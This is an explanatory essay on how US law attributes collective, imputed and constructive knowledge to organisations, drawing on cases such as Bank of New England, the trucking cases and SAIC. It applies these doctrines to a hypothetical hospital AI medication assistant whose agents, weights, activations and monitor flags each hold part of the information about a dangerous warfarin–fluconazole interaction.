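# Collective and imputed knowledge: who knows what an AI system's parts contain?

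## What it means to know, and where an AI system holds information

Collective knowledge and imputed knowledge are legal ideas about what an organisation knows. A company has no mind of its own, so when a case depends on whether the company knew something, a court decides which employees' knowledge counts. Often this is easy, because one manager knew all the relevant facts. It is harder when two employees each knew half of them and never talked, and harder still when nobody knew but anyone who checked would have found out.

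AI systems raise the same problem in a different form. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, holds a lot of information that never appears in its answers, and the companies that build and run these models store more in logs and databases. Information about a danger can be in several of these places while nobody acts on it. Whether anybody "knew" of the danger affects who is to blame and how much they pay.

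A hypothetical hospital runs a medication assistant on a model rented from an AI company. The company, which trained the model, is the developer, and the hospital, which runs it in a service, is the deployer. The assistant consists of several AI agents, each running the same model with its own instructions and tools. One agent reads a patient's chart, which lists warfarin, a blood thinner. Another processes a doctor's order for fluconazole, an antifungal drug. Fluconazole slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, and the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. The model learned this in training, but no output mentions it, the order goes through, and the patient bleeds.

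### Why it matters whether someone knew

American criminal law sorts fault by state of mind. The usual definitions come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many states have drawn on. A person acts purposely when they aim to cause the harm, and knowingly when they are aware that the harm is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they fail to notice such a risk but should have. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

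Justice Elena Kagan used two drivers to illustrate the upper grades of culpability in *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case that FindLaw reproduces. One driver steers straight at a neighbour he hates. The other, driving a getaway car, sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going, though he would much prefer an empty road. Kagan, writing for four justices, put both in the same class because each consciously turned a car on another person. In her account, which The ALI Adviser summarises, reckless and negligent people are less culpable because they show too little concern about a risk, whereas the getaway driver has made a choice about a particular victim.

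The law professor Diamantis (2019) writes in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that the law also uses these grades to separate criminal behaviour from merely harmful behaviour, and then to rank the criminal behaviour. Under the Code, a statute that names no state of mind requires at least recklessness. A person who simply failed to find out has therefore usually committed no crime, unless the legislature made negligence enough.

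Even where the legislature made negligence enough for a conviction, it punishes knowing violations more severely. EPA's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* lists the penalties for discharging a pollutant into American waters without a permit. A first conviction for doing it negligently carries up to a year in prison, a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 a day, or both. Doing it knowingly raises the maximum sentence to three years and doubles the fines. Polluters who also knew that they were putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury face up to 15 years in prison.

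Penalties for hospitals that breach the federal rules on patient data follow a finer scale. *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* (2006), in the eCFR (the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations), gives the definitions, and another part of the eCFR gives the current amounts. A hospital that did not know it was violating a rule, and would not have known with reasonable diligence, pays at least $145 per violation. The minimum rises to $1,461 if the hospital knew or would have known but was not wilfully neglectful. For wilful neglect, which means a conscious failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty, the minimum is $14,602 if the hospital corrects the problem within 30 days and $73,011 if it does not. The second tier is a deliberate exception to the general rule that knowledge is penalized more heavily than ignorance. Its minimum is the same whether the hospital knew or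 would have known, so a hospital in that tier gains nothing by having failed to look.

The Code has separate tests for knowing a circumstance and knowing a result. In the pharmacy example, suppose a human pharmacist sees both drugs on the screen, remembers the interaction, and lets the order through. She knows the circumstance, which is that this patient is about to take both drugs. She does not know the result in the Code's sense, because bleeding is a serious risk but far from practically certain. She is reckless as to the injury. A colleague who should have opened the chart but never did is negligent at most. When people argue about whether somebody "knew of the danger", they are usually arguing about whether that person saw the risk or missed it.

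The boundary between knowing and not knowing is blurry. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. Courts also have a doctrine of wilful blindness. As Diamantis recounts, the Supreme Court requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Most philosophers also require a belief to be justified before they call it knowledge, but Diamantis points out that criminal law requires only that the belief be true.

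The law's mental-state requirements vary. *Mens Rea*, an overview from the Congressional Research Service, counts dozens of mental-state terms in federal criminal law, many of them undefined. ("Mens rea" is the legal term for the mental state that a crime requires.) A patient who sues for compensation would ordinarily need to prove only negligence. Some civil claims do require knowledge. In a fraud case, for example, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false.

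### Imputation, aggregation and constructive knowledge

Three different operations can turn "somebody had some information" into "the company knew", and it is easy to run them together.

Imputation attributes one party's knowledge to another. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, gives the example of Isabella, an art collector who hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale closes, Bernard learns that Maisie has an unrecorded lien on the land, a claim she can enforce against the property itself. He buys it for Isabella anyway and never tells her. If the law imputes Bernard's knowledge to Isabella, she owns the land subject to Maisie's claim, as if she had known about it. DeMott grants that this is a legal fiction, but it deceives nobody, because lawyers understand it as a way of assigning responsibility rather than a description of what Isabella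 actually knew.

Bernard, however, did know. Imputation changes who is held responsible for knowledge but doesn't create any. Under the standard formulation from the American Law Institute, which drafted the Model Penal Code, the rule covers only facts that an agent "knows or has reason to know" and that are material to the agent's duties.

Aggregation combines what several people know into knowledge that none of them had. Diamantis imagines a gas pipeline that explodes. Back-office staff knew the safety standards, and field staff knew how the company was operating the pipe. Nobody knew both, so nobody knew that the company was breaking the standards. Under the traditional rule, respondeat superior, an employer answers for what an employee does and knows on the job, but a prosecutor has to find one employee who had all the relevant knowledge, and here no employee did. The collective knowledge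 doctrine, which a federal appeals court accepted in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), lets a court combine what the employees knew and attribute all of it to the company.

Aggregation gathers pieces of information but skips the step of working out what they add up to. In Diamantis's example, someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asks whether you have five dollars. You have all the information you need, but you don't know the answer until you add the amounts and get $4.94. Diamantis thinks the existing doctrines get this gap between information and knowledge wrong. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge*, he ranks them by reach. The narrowest, the control test, attributes knowledge to a company only when high-ranking staff are involved. Respondeat superior covers any single employee, whatever their rank, and the collective knowledge doctrine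 goes further by combining information held by different employees.

Constructive knowledge is knowledge the law attributes to someone who should have found out a fact, whether or not they did. Diamantis classes wilful blindness as constructive knowledge, which fits in the sense that the wilfully blind person never confirmed the fact. But that person already suspects something. Constructive knowledge in the wider sense also covers people who suspected nothing, if a reasonably careful person in their position would have learned the truth.

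Real rules can combine imputation with constructive knowledge. Under the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), a hospital must tell patients about a data breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. The breach counts as discovered on the first day the hospital knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The hospital is deemed to know whatever any member of its workforce or any agent, other than the person who committed the breach, knew or would have known with that diligence. This is not aggregation, because there must still be one person who knew or would have known. The rule doesn't apply to drug interactions, but it shows how far a legislator or regulator can go without combining what different people know.

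Suppose the invented hospital had no AI, and a nurse knew about the warfarin while a pharmacy clerk knew about the fluconazole. Attributing the nurse's knowledge to the hospital would be imputation. Combining what the nurse and the clerk knew, and treating the hospital as knowing about the danger, would be aggregation. If a court treated the hospital as knowing what a routine check of the chart would have revealed, it would be relying on constructive knowledge.

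The word "agent" can mislead when software replaces the nurse and the clerk. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, and DeMott's definition requires both sides to consent. An AI agent is a program, and calling it an agent does not make it the hospital's agent in Bernard's sense. The law needs some further reason to impute what an AI agent "knows".

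### Where an AI system holds information

A language model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting text. The fact about warfarin and fluconazole ends up encoded somewhere in the weights because the training data contained it, probably many times, and not because anybody wrote it in by hand. When the trained model handles an input, it uses the weights to compute a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and produces its output from them. The activations differ for every input and are lost afterwards unless somebody saves them.

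Developers design the training process, but according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), they do not need to understand the mechanisms that the network learns, and in almost all cases they do not. Having a file is therefore different from being able to read it, and the difference matters for nearly every row of the table below. The table assumes the usual commercial arrangement, in which the developer's servers run the model and the hospital reaches it over the internet.

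| Where | What is there | Can the model use it? | Can the deployer read it? | Can the developer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text the model learned from | Only through what training left in the weights | Rarely | Yes, by searching; there is too much to go through by hand |
| Weights | Billions of numbers that encode what the model learned | Yes, in every computation | No | Has the file, can interpret little of it |
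| Activations | Numbers computed while handling one input | Yes, while it is running | No | Only by saving or scanning them at the time, and then only in part |
| Written reasoning | Working notes the model produces before its answer | Yes, during that task | Sometimes in full, sometimes only a summary | Usually |
| Memory and tool results | Saved notes, chart entries, database look-ups | Only what the software places in its input | Yes | If they pass through its servers and the contract allows it |
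| Monitor scores | Ratings from an automated check | Usually not | If it runs the monitor or the developer shares the scores | If it runs the monitor |
| Logs | Records of inputs, outputs and actions | Only with a tool for searching them | Its own | Its own, for as long as it keeps them |
| Other agents | Whatever another agent has received | Only what that agent passes on | Yes, if it runs all of them and keeps records | In fragments, as separate requests to its servers |

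Contracts and technical choices change who has access to what. For example, a hospital can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own machines. The hospital then has interpretability access, which researchers usually call white-box access, and can inspect the model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. The developer may see nothing of what happens at the hospital.

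Researchers often interpret activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information. To build one for drug interactions, an engineer would run the model on many prescriptions, some dangerous and some safe, record the activations, and train the classifier to distinguish the two groups. The probe would then produce a score for each new prescription. Sharkey and colleagues list two weaknesses of the method. It requires carefully chosen examples of a well-defined concept, and it detects correlations that may have nothing to do with what drives the model's behaviour. Experiments are needed to establish how accurate probes are. A more basic limit is that a probe finds only what someone trained it to find. The activations in the hospital's system could contain a clear sign of danger, but if nobody had built a drug-interaction probe, there would be no score for anyone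 to see.

General facts in the weights are easier to consult than all this suggests. A person with access to the model can't look up "warfarin" in the file, but can ask about the two drugs, and a good model will probably answer correctly. That general question won't supply the fact about this patient, though. The danger to her can be detected only where her chart, the order and the pharmacology are available together.

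### One patient, four stages

How close the pieces of information came to being combined matters, so the hospital example has four versions, all with the same patient, drugs and injury.

In the first version, the information is only *stored*. The warfarin entry is in the first agent's input, and the fluconazole order is in the second agent's. Both agents run on the same weights, so each has the pharmacology available. But each has only one of the two facts about the patient, and no computation in the system uses both.

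In the second version, the information is *combined*. The first agent passes its summary of the chart to the second, which now has both the warfarin entry and the order. As the second agent processes them, a pattern corresponding to a dangerous interaction appears in its activations. Its output is still a routine confirmation, and its written reasoning does not mention bleeding. In Diamantis's terms, the sum is done, though no human has seen the answer.

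In the third version, a monitor has *flagged* the danger. The hospital runs a probe on the activations, or some other automated check on the agents' traffic, and it gives this order a high score. The score goes into a queue with a few hundred others, and nobody opens it before the patient takes the drug.

In the fourth version, a person has *read* the flag. A pharmacist on the hospital's staff opens it, sees what it is about, and moves on to the next item. This is an easy case legally, because she was aware of the risk and the hospital's liability for what she knew is a matter of ordinary imputation. If an engineer at the developer had read the flag instead, the same rule would impute the engineer's knowledge first to the developer, and imputing it to the hospital would require a separate argument.

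The three earlier versions have no such person. In the flagged version, the only missing step is for somebody to open a queue that the hospital itself had set up. In the stored version, somebody would have had to connect two agents that the hospital had built to work separately. The combined version is the strangest, because the information has been joined inside a machine and it is unclear whether that gives anyone knowledge. Philosophers dispute whether an internal representation, meaning a pattern in a model's weights or activations that carries information about something, is a belief at all. The question here is what follows for the model and the organisations behind it if the pattern does carry the information.

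## The case for adding up what each part knows

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court could treat the hospital as knowing of the danger even in the stored version of the example, where no single part of the system has all the facts. American courts developed the doctrine to cover what employees know, and its leading case is about cash withdrawals from a bank.

### Thirty-one withdrawals

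In the 1980s, federal rules gave banks 15 days to report any customer's cash transaction of more than $10,000. James McDonough, a regular at one branch of the Bank of New England, made out cheques to cash for $5,000 to $9,000 each. As Judge Bownes recounts in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), on each of 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, McDonough gave two to four of these cheques to one teller, who paid him a lump sum of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

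The bank argued that several cheques meant several transactions, each under the limit. The appeals court disagreed, because the rules defined a transaction as a physical transfer of cash, and each visit involved only one. The remaining issue was the bank's state of mind, because failing to file was a crime only if the bank did it "willfully", which required knowledge of the reporting rule and a specific intent to disobey it.

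The trial judge had told the jury it could find that the bank knew the rule if any employee knew, in the course of the job, that multiple cheques required a report. This was ordinary imputation. The jury could also add up what all the employees knew. If Employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the judge said, "the bank knows them all". The jury could find wilfulness if some employee had wilfully failed to file, or if the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". It could judge indifference by what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, check that they followed it and carry out its own policies.

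The bank objected that a jury could now convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. It argued that a company does not have a piece of information when one part of the company has half of it and another part has the other half. Bownes answered that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the total of what its parts know. He called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company divided into compartments. Any protection for a merely careless bank had to come from the instruction on wilfulness, which Bownes read as excluding accidents and mistakes.

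The case is weaker authority on scattered information than its reputation suggests. The pieces of knowledge in the judge's instruction were facets of a legal requirement. She did not tell the jury to combine one teller's knowledge of one withdrawal with another teller's knowledge of a second, and this was unnecessary because on each visit one teller saw all the cheques and handed over all the cash.

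There was also evidence that individual employees knew everything that mattered. According to Bownes, two head tellers knew both how McDonough made his withdrawals and what the bank had to report. A former teller testified that one of them, Patricia Murphy, had once deliberately failed to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff guessed that he was a bookie and suspected him of splitting the cheques to avoid a report. Bownes was reading the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeals courts do in such challenges, and both head tellers had been acquitted at trial of aiding the bank's failure to file. Still, the jury could have convicted the bank without adding up what different employees knew.

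Some later accounts differ. Diamantis writes that individual tellers cashed the cheques separately, that another employee knew the reporting rule but not the transactions, and that the employees escaped conviction because none of them knew both. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, also says McDonough used different tellers, but adds that some of them probably knew they were breaking the rules. Bownes describes one teller per visit and gives no reason for the acquittals.

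The same appeals court had decided a case closer to the separate-tellers story two years earlier, in *United States v. Anzalone*. As Bownes summarises it, Anzalone bought three cheques from three tellers at two branches in one day, then nine more on nine later days, each for less than $10,000. The court reversed his conviction for aiding the bank's failure to report, because the bank did not know that he was splitting up his purchases. It did not decide whether the bank should have reported the first day's purchases on their own.

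Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), lawyers at a firm that defends companies, go further in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*. They argue that the court upheld the bank's conviction because a head teller had acted wilfully, which is ordinary respondeat superior. This slightly oversimplifies the ruling, because Bownes also held that the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. But the lawyers are right that the result did not depend on aggregation. They add that federal prosecutors have been retreating from the doctrine. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then running the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that foreign bribery enforcement should focus on individual misconduct and not on "collective knowledge theories".

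### The trucking cases

The doctrine predates Bownes, who cited a series of older cases against trucking companies. Several of these cases bear more directly on scattered information, because the scattered pieces were facts about what drivers were doing.

In *United States v. Sawyer Transport, Inc.*, Neville (1971) considered a company that received about 9,000 drivers' logs a month. In some, a driver had falsely recorded that he was off duty or in another place when an official was citing him, usually for an overweight load. One employee handled the logs and another handled the citations, and the company argued that neither knew what the other did. Neville held that the company knew the logs were false, because it could have gleaned this "from its own records". He saw no legal merit in company officials' protest that checking the logs would cost too much. A government inspector's warning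 about false logs in 1967 also counted against the company.

A person can tell that a log is false only by comparing it with the citation. Neville therefore attributed to the company a conclusion that, by its own account, no employee had drawn. The Bank of New England instruction does not go that far.

His main precedent helps prosecutors less than it seems to. In *Inland Freight Lines v. United States*, Bratton (1951) attributed to a trucking company both one employee's knowledge of the logs and another's knowledge of reports that contradicted them, but the court reversed the conviction. On a second appeal, Judge Pickett explained that the court had reversed because the trial judge wrongly let the jury treat negligence, or a failure to check certain documents, as knowing and wilful. So the court was willing to add up what the two employees knew, but not to treat a failure to compare documents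 as enough for guilt.

Two of the other trucking cases hardly involve aggregation at all. In *Riss & Company, Inc. v. United States* (Matthes 1958), drivers had honestly recorded their illegal hours in their logs, but the clerk who should have reported them did not, and nobody at the company admitted to having noticed. The court upheld the conviction because "the means were present" to detect the violations. That is constructive knowledge, since anyone who read a log could see the whole violation. In *Steere Tank Lines, Inc. v. United States* (Bell 1964), ordinary imputation was enough because the terminal manager knew that the drivers were falsifying their logs. The company's records were also scattered, with the logs going to Albuquerque and the Colorado entry receipts that exposed them going to Dallas.

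The passage Bownes quoted at length comes from *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (1974), in which Judge Dalton had to decide whether a company had knowingly let two sick drivers work. Each driver's wife had phoned the dispatcher to say that her husband was ill, and the dispatcher had replied that a letter recording an unexcused absence would go into the driver's file. Each driver then called back and asked to work after all. Nail, who had hurt his back, drove in September 1972. Brown, who had an ear infection, set out one night in October and vomited after driving 110 miles.

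Dalton acquitted the company over Nail but convicted it over Brown, because by the time Brown drove, the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters. The grievance gave the company notice that the letters worried drivers and might push them into working while ill. Dalton added that notice to what the dispatcher had heard on the phone and concluded that the company had enough information to know that Brown was unfit to drive. He fined the company $100.

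In Dalton's view, a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee received all the information and "would have comprehended its full import". His test is to imagine one person with all the pieces and ask what that person would have understood. In Brown's case, the pieces made it likely that he was unfit but did not prove it, since about three hours passed between the two phone calls and he could have been feeling better by then.

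### The company knows A, B and C

Diamantis points out that the collective knowledge doctrine has two readings, and that courts state one and apply the other. Suppose a bank teller knows (A) that a customer withdrew $5,500 from him, and a teller at another branch knows (B) that a customer withdrew $5,500 from her. The same person made both withdrawals. A third employee knows (C) that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. None of the three knows what the others know.

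On the stated reading, the bank knows only A, B and C. It does not know that it must file a report, because that is a fourth fact, which nobody has inferred from the other three. On the permissive reading, the bank also knows whatever relevant facts follow from A, B and C, including that it must file.

Diamantis thinks the Bank of New England court applied the permissive reading without noticing. But he relies on a version of the facts with separate tellers, while in the opinion a single teller had the total. The trucking cases support him better. In Neville's case, the conclusion that the logs were false came from combining two sets of records, and Dalton's phrase "full import" amounts to the permissive reading.

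Logicians have a concept that closely matches the permissive reading, called distributed knowledge. Its definition starts from possibilities, meaning complete ways the world might be. For each member *i* of a group, let *P*ᵢ be the set of possibilities that *i* cannot rule out. The member knows a statement if it is true in every possibility in *P*ᵢ. The group has distributed knowledge of a statement φ if φ is true in every possibility that no member can rule out:

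*D*(φ) holds exactly when φ is true throughout *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

On the stated reading, by contrast, the company knows φ only if some member already knows it, meaning that φ is true throughout that member's set.

In the $5,500 example, suppose both withdrawals happened on the same day and each teller noted the customer's account number. The first teller can rule out every possibility in which that account did not pay out $5,500 at his counter. He cannot rule out that the customer made no other withdrawal, so he does not know that the total passed $10,000. The second teller is in the same position. The third employee can rule out every reporting limit except $10,000 but knows nothing about the customer. In every possibility that none of the three can rule out, the account paid out $11,000 and the limit is $10,000. The bank therefore has distributed knowledge that a report is due, although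 no employee knows it.

This conclusion depends on the tellers remembering the account number. If they remember only "a customer", two strangers could each have withdrawn $5,500, and pooling everything the employees know would not show that a report was due. Distributed knowledge covers only what follows from the information the members have, so an investigator who later matches faces on the security cameras is adding new information.

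Distributed knowledge only roughly matches the permissive reading. It includes every logical consequence of the pooled facts, however remote, whereas Diamantis speaks of relevant inferences, and critics object that no person or company could know everything its knowledge implies. In another respect, it is narrower than the knowledge courts have attributed to companies, because it covers only what the pooled facts guarantee. T.I.M.E.-D.C. had no distributed knowledge that Brown was unfit, since he might have recovered before he drove, but Dalton convicted the company on an inference about what was likely.

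The choice of reading can also determine whether a bank had a duty to report at all. In April 1987 the Treasury amended its rule to require a bank to combine same-day cash transactions if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person. On the stated reading, the bank with the two $5,500 withdrawals lacks that knowledge, so it has nothing to report.

### Buying immunity by dividing information

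If the case law is this thin, the argument for aggregation has to rest mostly on what happens without it. Diamantis, who thinks the current doctrine goes too far, points out that under respondeat superior, the more any one employee knows, the easier it is to prosecute the company. A company therefore does best to leave information about its compliance scattered. It can put people in distant offices or give them different databases, and its middle managers can learn which information their superiors would rather not hear. In a large company, dividing up the work scatters the information even if nobody tries to.

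Diamantis asks why the office staff and the field staff in his pipeline example never talked. A technical fault that nobody could have known about may have prevented it. Executives may have seen the need for a channel between the two groups and decided that it cost too much. Or an executive may have closed an existing channel to protect the company from prosecution. Respondeat superior leads to an acquittal in all three cases. Wilful blindness does not apply even to the last executive, because it covers people who keep themselves ignorant, and she kept other people ignorant.

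Equal treatment is another reason to add up what each part knows. A self-employed haulier who files his own driver's logs and pays his own fines knows when a log is false. If he hires one clerk to file the logs and another to pay the fines, a rule that requires one person to know everything relevant makes the same business innocent, even though the roads are no safer.

Aggregation removes that advantage, but it also applies to companies that did nothing wrong. Elliott imagines a tax preparation firm where one employee files a false return in good faith while the colleague who knows the truth is home sick. Under a broad version of the doctrine, the firm knew the return was false.

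A partial answer is that the prosecution in the bank case and the trucking cases had to prove wilfulness as well as knowledge, and Bell, following the Supreme Court, treated the two as separate elements. A court could then count knowledge generously and rely on the wilfulness requirement to let off the firm with the sick employee. This works only if the offence requires wilfulness. If a statute requires only that the company acted "knowingly", aggregation could be enough to establish the guilty mind, and several courts have refused to allow that even in civil cases.

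Elliott would keep aggregation but change what it proves. He sees the sum of the employees' knowledge as evidence that the company had the information it needed to obey the law but had built a system that could not use it, rather than as evidence of a corporate mind. He would have courts ask whether the company's practices, policies and resources let it take in and process what the law required it to notice. This test would suit AI systems fairly well, since a court could apply it without deciding whether a program has mental states.

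### Agents and weights in place of employees

Suppose a court counted what the medication assistant's parts contain the way it counts what employees know. In the stored version, A is the first agent's warfarin entry, B is the second agent's fluconazole order, and C is the interaction between the two drugs, which the weights encode. Both agents' records carry the same patient number.

On the stated reading, the hospital knows A, B and C but not that this order endangers this patient. On the permissive reading, it also knows that the order endangers her, because she is at risk in every possibility consistent with all three. The hospital then knows of a risk, but not of the injury, so a prosecutor alleging recklessness would still have to show that someone consciously disregarded the risk.

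The two readings agree about the combined version. If the pattern in the second agent's activations counts as something a part of the system knows, one part has the conclusion, and the stated reading attributes it to the hospital without any inference by the court. The readings disagree only about the stored version, where nothing has combined the separate pieces of information.

The argument about immunity is stronger for AI agents than for employees. People in separate departments still have lunch together and forward each other's emails, but software agents share only what the system passes between them, so a company can easily keep two facts completely apart. If the law required a single knower, and an agent could be one, a company could reduce its exposure by showing each agent as little as possible. Its engineers might do the same for good reasons, such as protecting patients' privacy,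 and the separation would look the same from outside.

The weights make aggregation harder to defend because they contribute a large share of published medicine and much else, whereas the third employee in the $5,500 example contributed one rule. Once a court combines the weights with every chart and order in the building, the permissive reading treats the hospital as knowing every hazard that follows, including hazards no pharmacist would think to look for. The trial judge in the bank case counted only what employees knew within the scope of their jobs, and a court could similarly count only information that bears on the assistant's task. That limit would exclude what the model has learned about maritime law, but for a medication assistant it would still include all of pharmacology.

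Errors cause a more technical problem. The definition of distributed knowledge assumes that each member's information is true, so pooling it never rules out the real world. But charts go out of date, and models learn falsehoods. If two pieces of information contradict each other, pooling them rules out every possibility, and by the definition the group then "knows" every statement. A court would first have to decide which pieces were false and discard them, and it would be doing so in hindsight, after the patient had bled.

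The bank and trucking cases added up what one company's own people knew, but here a court would be combining what is in the hospital's chart with what is in the developer's weights. This makes little difference for warfarin and fluconazole, because the hospital employs pharmacists who learned about the interaction in their training and can supply C. It would matter for a hazard that none of the pharmacists had heard of and that only the model had learned from its training data.

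## The case for requiring a single knower

Several American courts refuse to combine what a single company's employees know. On this view, a company knows of a danger only if at least one person in it does. The hospital in the warfarin example would therefore know of the danger only in the fourth version, where a pharmacist reads the flag, unless a court counted a program as a knower.

### A contractor with clients on both sides

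In 1992 and again in 1999, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired SAIC, an engineering company, to advise it on recycling slightly radioactive material from nuclear facilities. As Judge Tatel recounts in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), SAIC agreed not to take on work that might bias its advice and to disclose any conflict of interest that arose. It certified several times that it had no such conflicts.

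SAIC was also working for companies with a stake in the answer. It was a subcontractor on the clean-up of government buildings at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for British Nuclear Fuels, which intended to sell recycled material from the site. It also worked for Bechtel Jacobs, another Oak Ridge contractor, estimating radiation doses and analysing the costs and benefits of recycling. The government alleged that an SAIC employee had pasted parts of an NRC report into a report for Bechtel Jacobs. One SAIC vice-president worked on the NRC contract while serving on the board of a trade association that campaigned for national recycling standards. After a member of the public raised the matter at an open meeting in October 1999, the NRC started asking questions and then ordered SAIC to stop work.

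The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for federal money. Under the Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. SAIC's invoices described its work accurately, but the government argued that they were still false because SAIC was asking for payment while hiding a breach of contract. It had to prove that SAIC knew about the breach and knew that it mattered to the NRC's decision to pay. SAIC replied that it had reasonably seen no conflict, since the NRC had no authority over work at Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy site.

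The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that SAIC acted knowingly. They could find one employee who knew of a conflict, or who was deliberately ignorant or reckless about it. Alternatively, they could treat everything that SAIC's employees and agents knew "as if it was added together" and ask whether the total gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. The jury found SAIC liable for 60 false claims and 17 false statements. After the judge tripled the damages and added penalties, SAIC owed about $6.5 million, of which $78 was for breach of contract.

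The appeals court threw out the False Claims Act verdict and ordered a new trial. Tatel explained that Congress had written the definition of "knowingly" in 1986 to catch executives who shield themselves from what their subordinates are doing, but not to punish honest mistakes or mere negligence. The instruction on pooled knowledge exceeded that limit because it allowed the jury to find against SAIC even if it believed that nobody there knew about both the NRC contract and the other clients, or was reckless in not knowing, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Borrowing a phrase from an earlier case, Tatel objected to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who may never have been in contact.

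The government relied on the Bank of New England case. Tatel answered that the guilty intent there had depended on particular employees. The court in that case had worried that companies would escape liability by dividing up what they know, but the False Claims Act already deals with that. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff can use that structure to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

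Tatel's ruling bars a jury from adding together pieces of innocent knowledge, but it doesn't always require one guilty employee. Tatel thought a jury could have found against SAIC without pooling employees' knowledge, because some employees knew about both the NRC's rules and the other clients. He ordered a new trial because he could not tell whether the jury had reasoned that way. He also said that a jury could find the company reckless from evidence about its "systems and structure", which leaves room for an organisation to be at fault in how it was built.

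### How much the one person has to know

Tatel's phrase about scraps comes from Judge Shedd's opinion in *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003). Westinghouse managed much of the work at a Department of Energy site in South Carolina, where one of its managers, James Smith, was trying to rescue a training programme that had fallen behind. His main assistant, Michael Kirkpatrick, was on loan from another company, General Physics. When Smith's team decided to hire a subcontractor, General Physics won the work, although another bidder was cheaper. A colleague had warned Smith that Kirkpatrick was seeing documents that would give a bidder an unfair advantage. General Physics nevertheless certified that it had no conflict of interest, and William Bowers, a Westinghouse procurement specialist, sent the certificate to the government.

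Westinghouse argued that neither man knew enough. There was no evidence that Bowers knew of the conflict, or that Smith knew about the certificate. Shedd refused to require one employee to know both, because companies would set up separate "certifying" offices whose staff knew nothing about the contracts they were certifying. It was enough that Smith knew all the facts that made the certificate false. The court could combine his knowledge with Bowers's act of sending the certificate.

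Shedd said explicitly that this was not collective knowledge. It would have been if Smith had known only that General Physics had seen sensitive documents, while someone else knew only that the company was bidding. Tatel rightly cites Shedd's opinion as a warning against aggregation, but Shedd did not have to decide whether aggregation was ever allowed. The government had asked for a collective knowledge instruction, and he upheld the verdict without one.

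If the hospital's pharmacist read the flag and an AI agent then released the order, the agent would be in roughly Bowers's position. The hospital could not defend itself by pointing out that the agent had never seen the flag.

Investors who sue for securities fraud must prove scienter, the mental state required for such a claim, and courts disagree about whether they must identify the person who had it. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a federal appeals court looked at the officials who made or approved the misleading statement, or supplied information for it, rather than at the combined knowledge of all employees. Judge Richard Posner was more flexible in *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008). He imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Somebody senior enough to approve the announcement must have known that it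 was false, so investors could sue the company without naming that person. In *Teamsters v. Dynex Capital* (2008), another appeals court agreed that investors could do this, but held that the investors in that case had not alleged enough.

The investors in Posner's example cannot name the person who knew, but they still have to convince the court that some real person did, so the example is not one of aggregation, though it is easy to mistake for it. Nyquist and colleagues quote a 1988 decision that makes the same distinction. Under that decision, a company may be charged with its employees' collective knowledge, but not with a guilty state of mind that no single employee had. They also note that in 2013 another appeals court declined to say whether it accepted a doctrine of corporate scienter at all.

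### Prosecutors and courts in 2026

Federal prosecutors have moved towards the single-knower view. As Nyquist and colleagues reported in March 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche and Matthew Galeotti told a conference in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they could also charge an individual whose conduct can be imputed to it. Galeotti acknowledged there might be exceptions. This is a policy about which cases to bring, and a later administration could reverse it in time to prosecute conduct that occurred under this one.

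The courts have not settled on a rule. Judges in some criminal cases still accept that a company knows what its employees collectively know, but they have generally refused to combine employees' states of mind into a criminal intent. The prosecution of the utility PG&E under the pipeline safety laws illustrates both positions. In 2015 a federal judge let the indictment stand even though prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. At trial the following year, he told the jury that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had done so.

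Massachusetts courts allow pooling where a crime requires only knowledge, and forbid it where the crime requires intent or recklessness. The Model Penal Code ranks knowledge as more culpable than recklessness, so a Massachusetts prosecutor could, oddly, use scattered information to prove the worse state of mind but not the milder one.

### Negligence under another name

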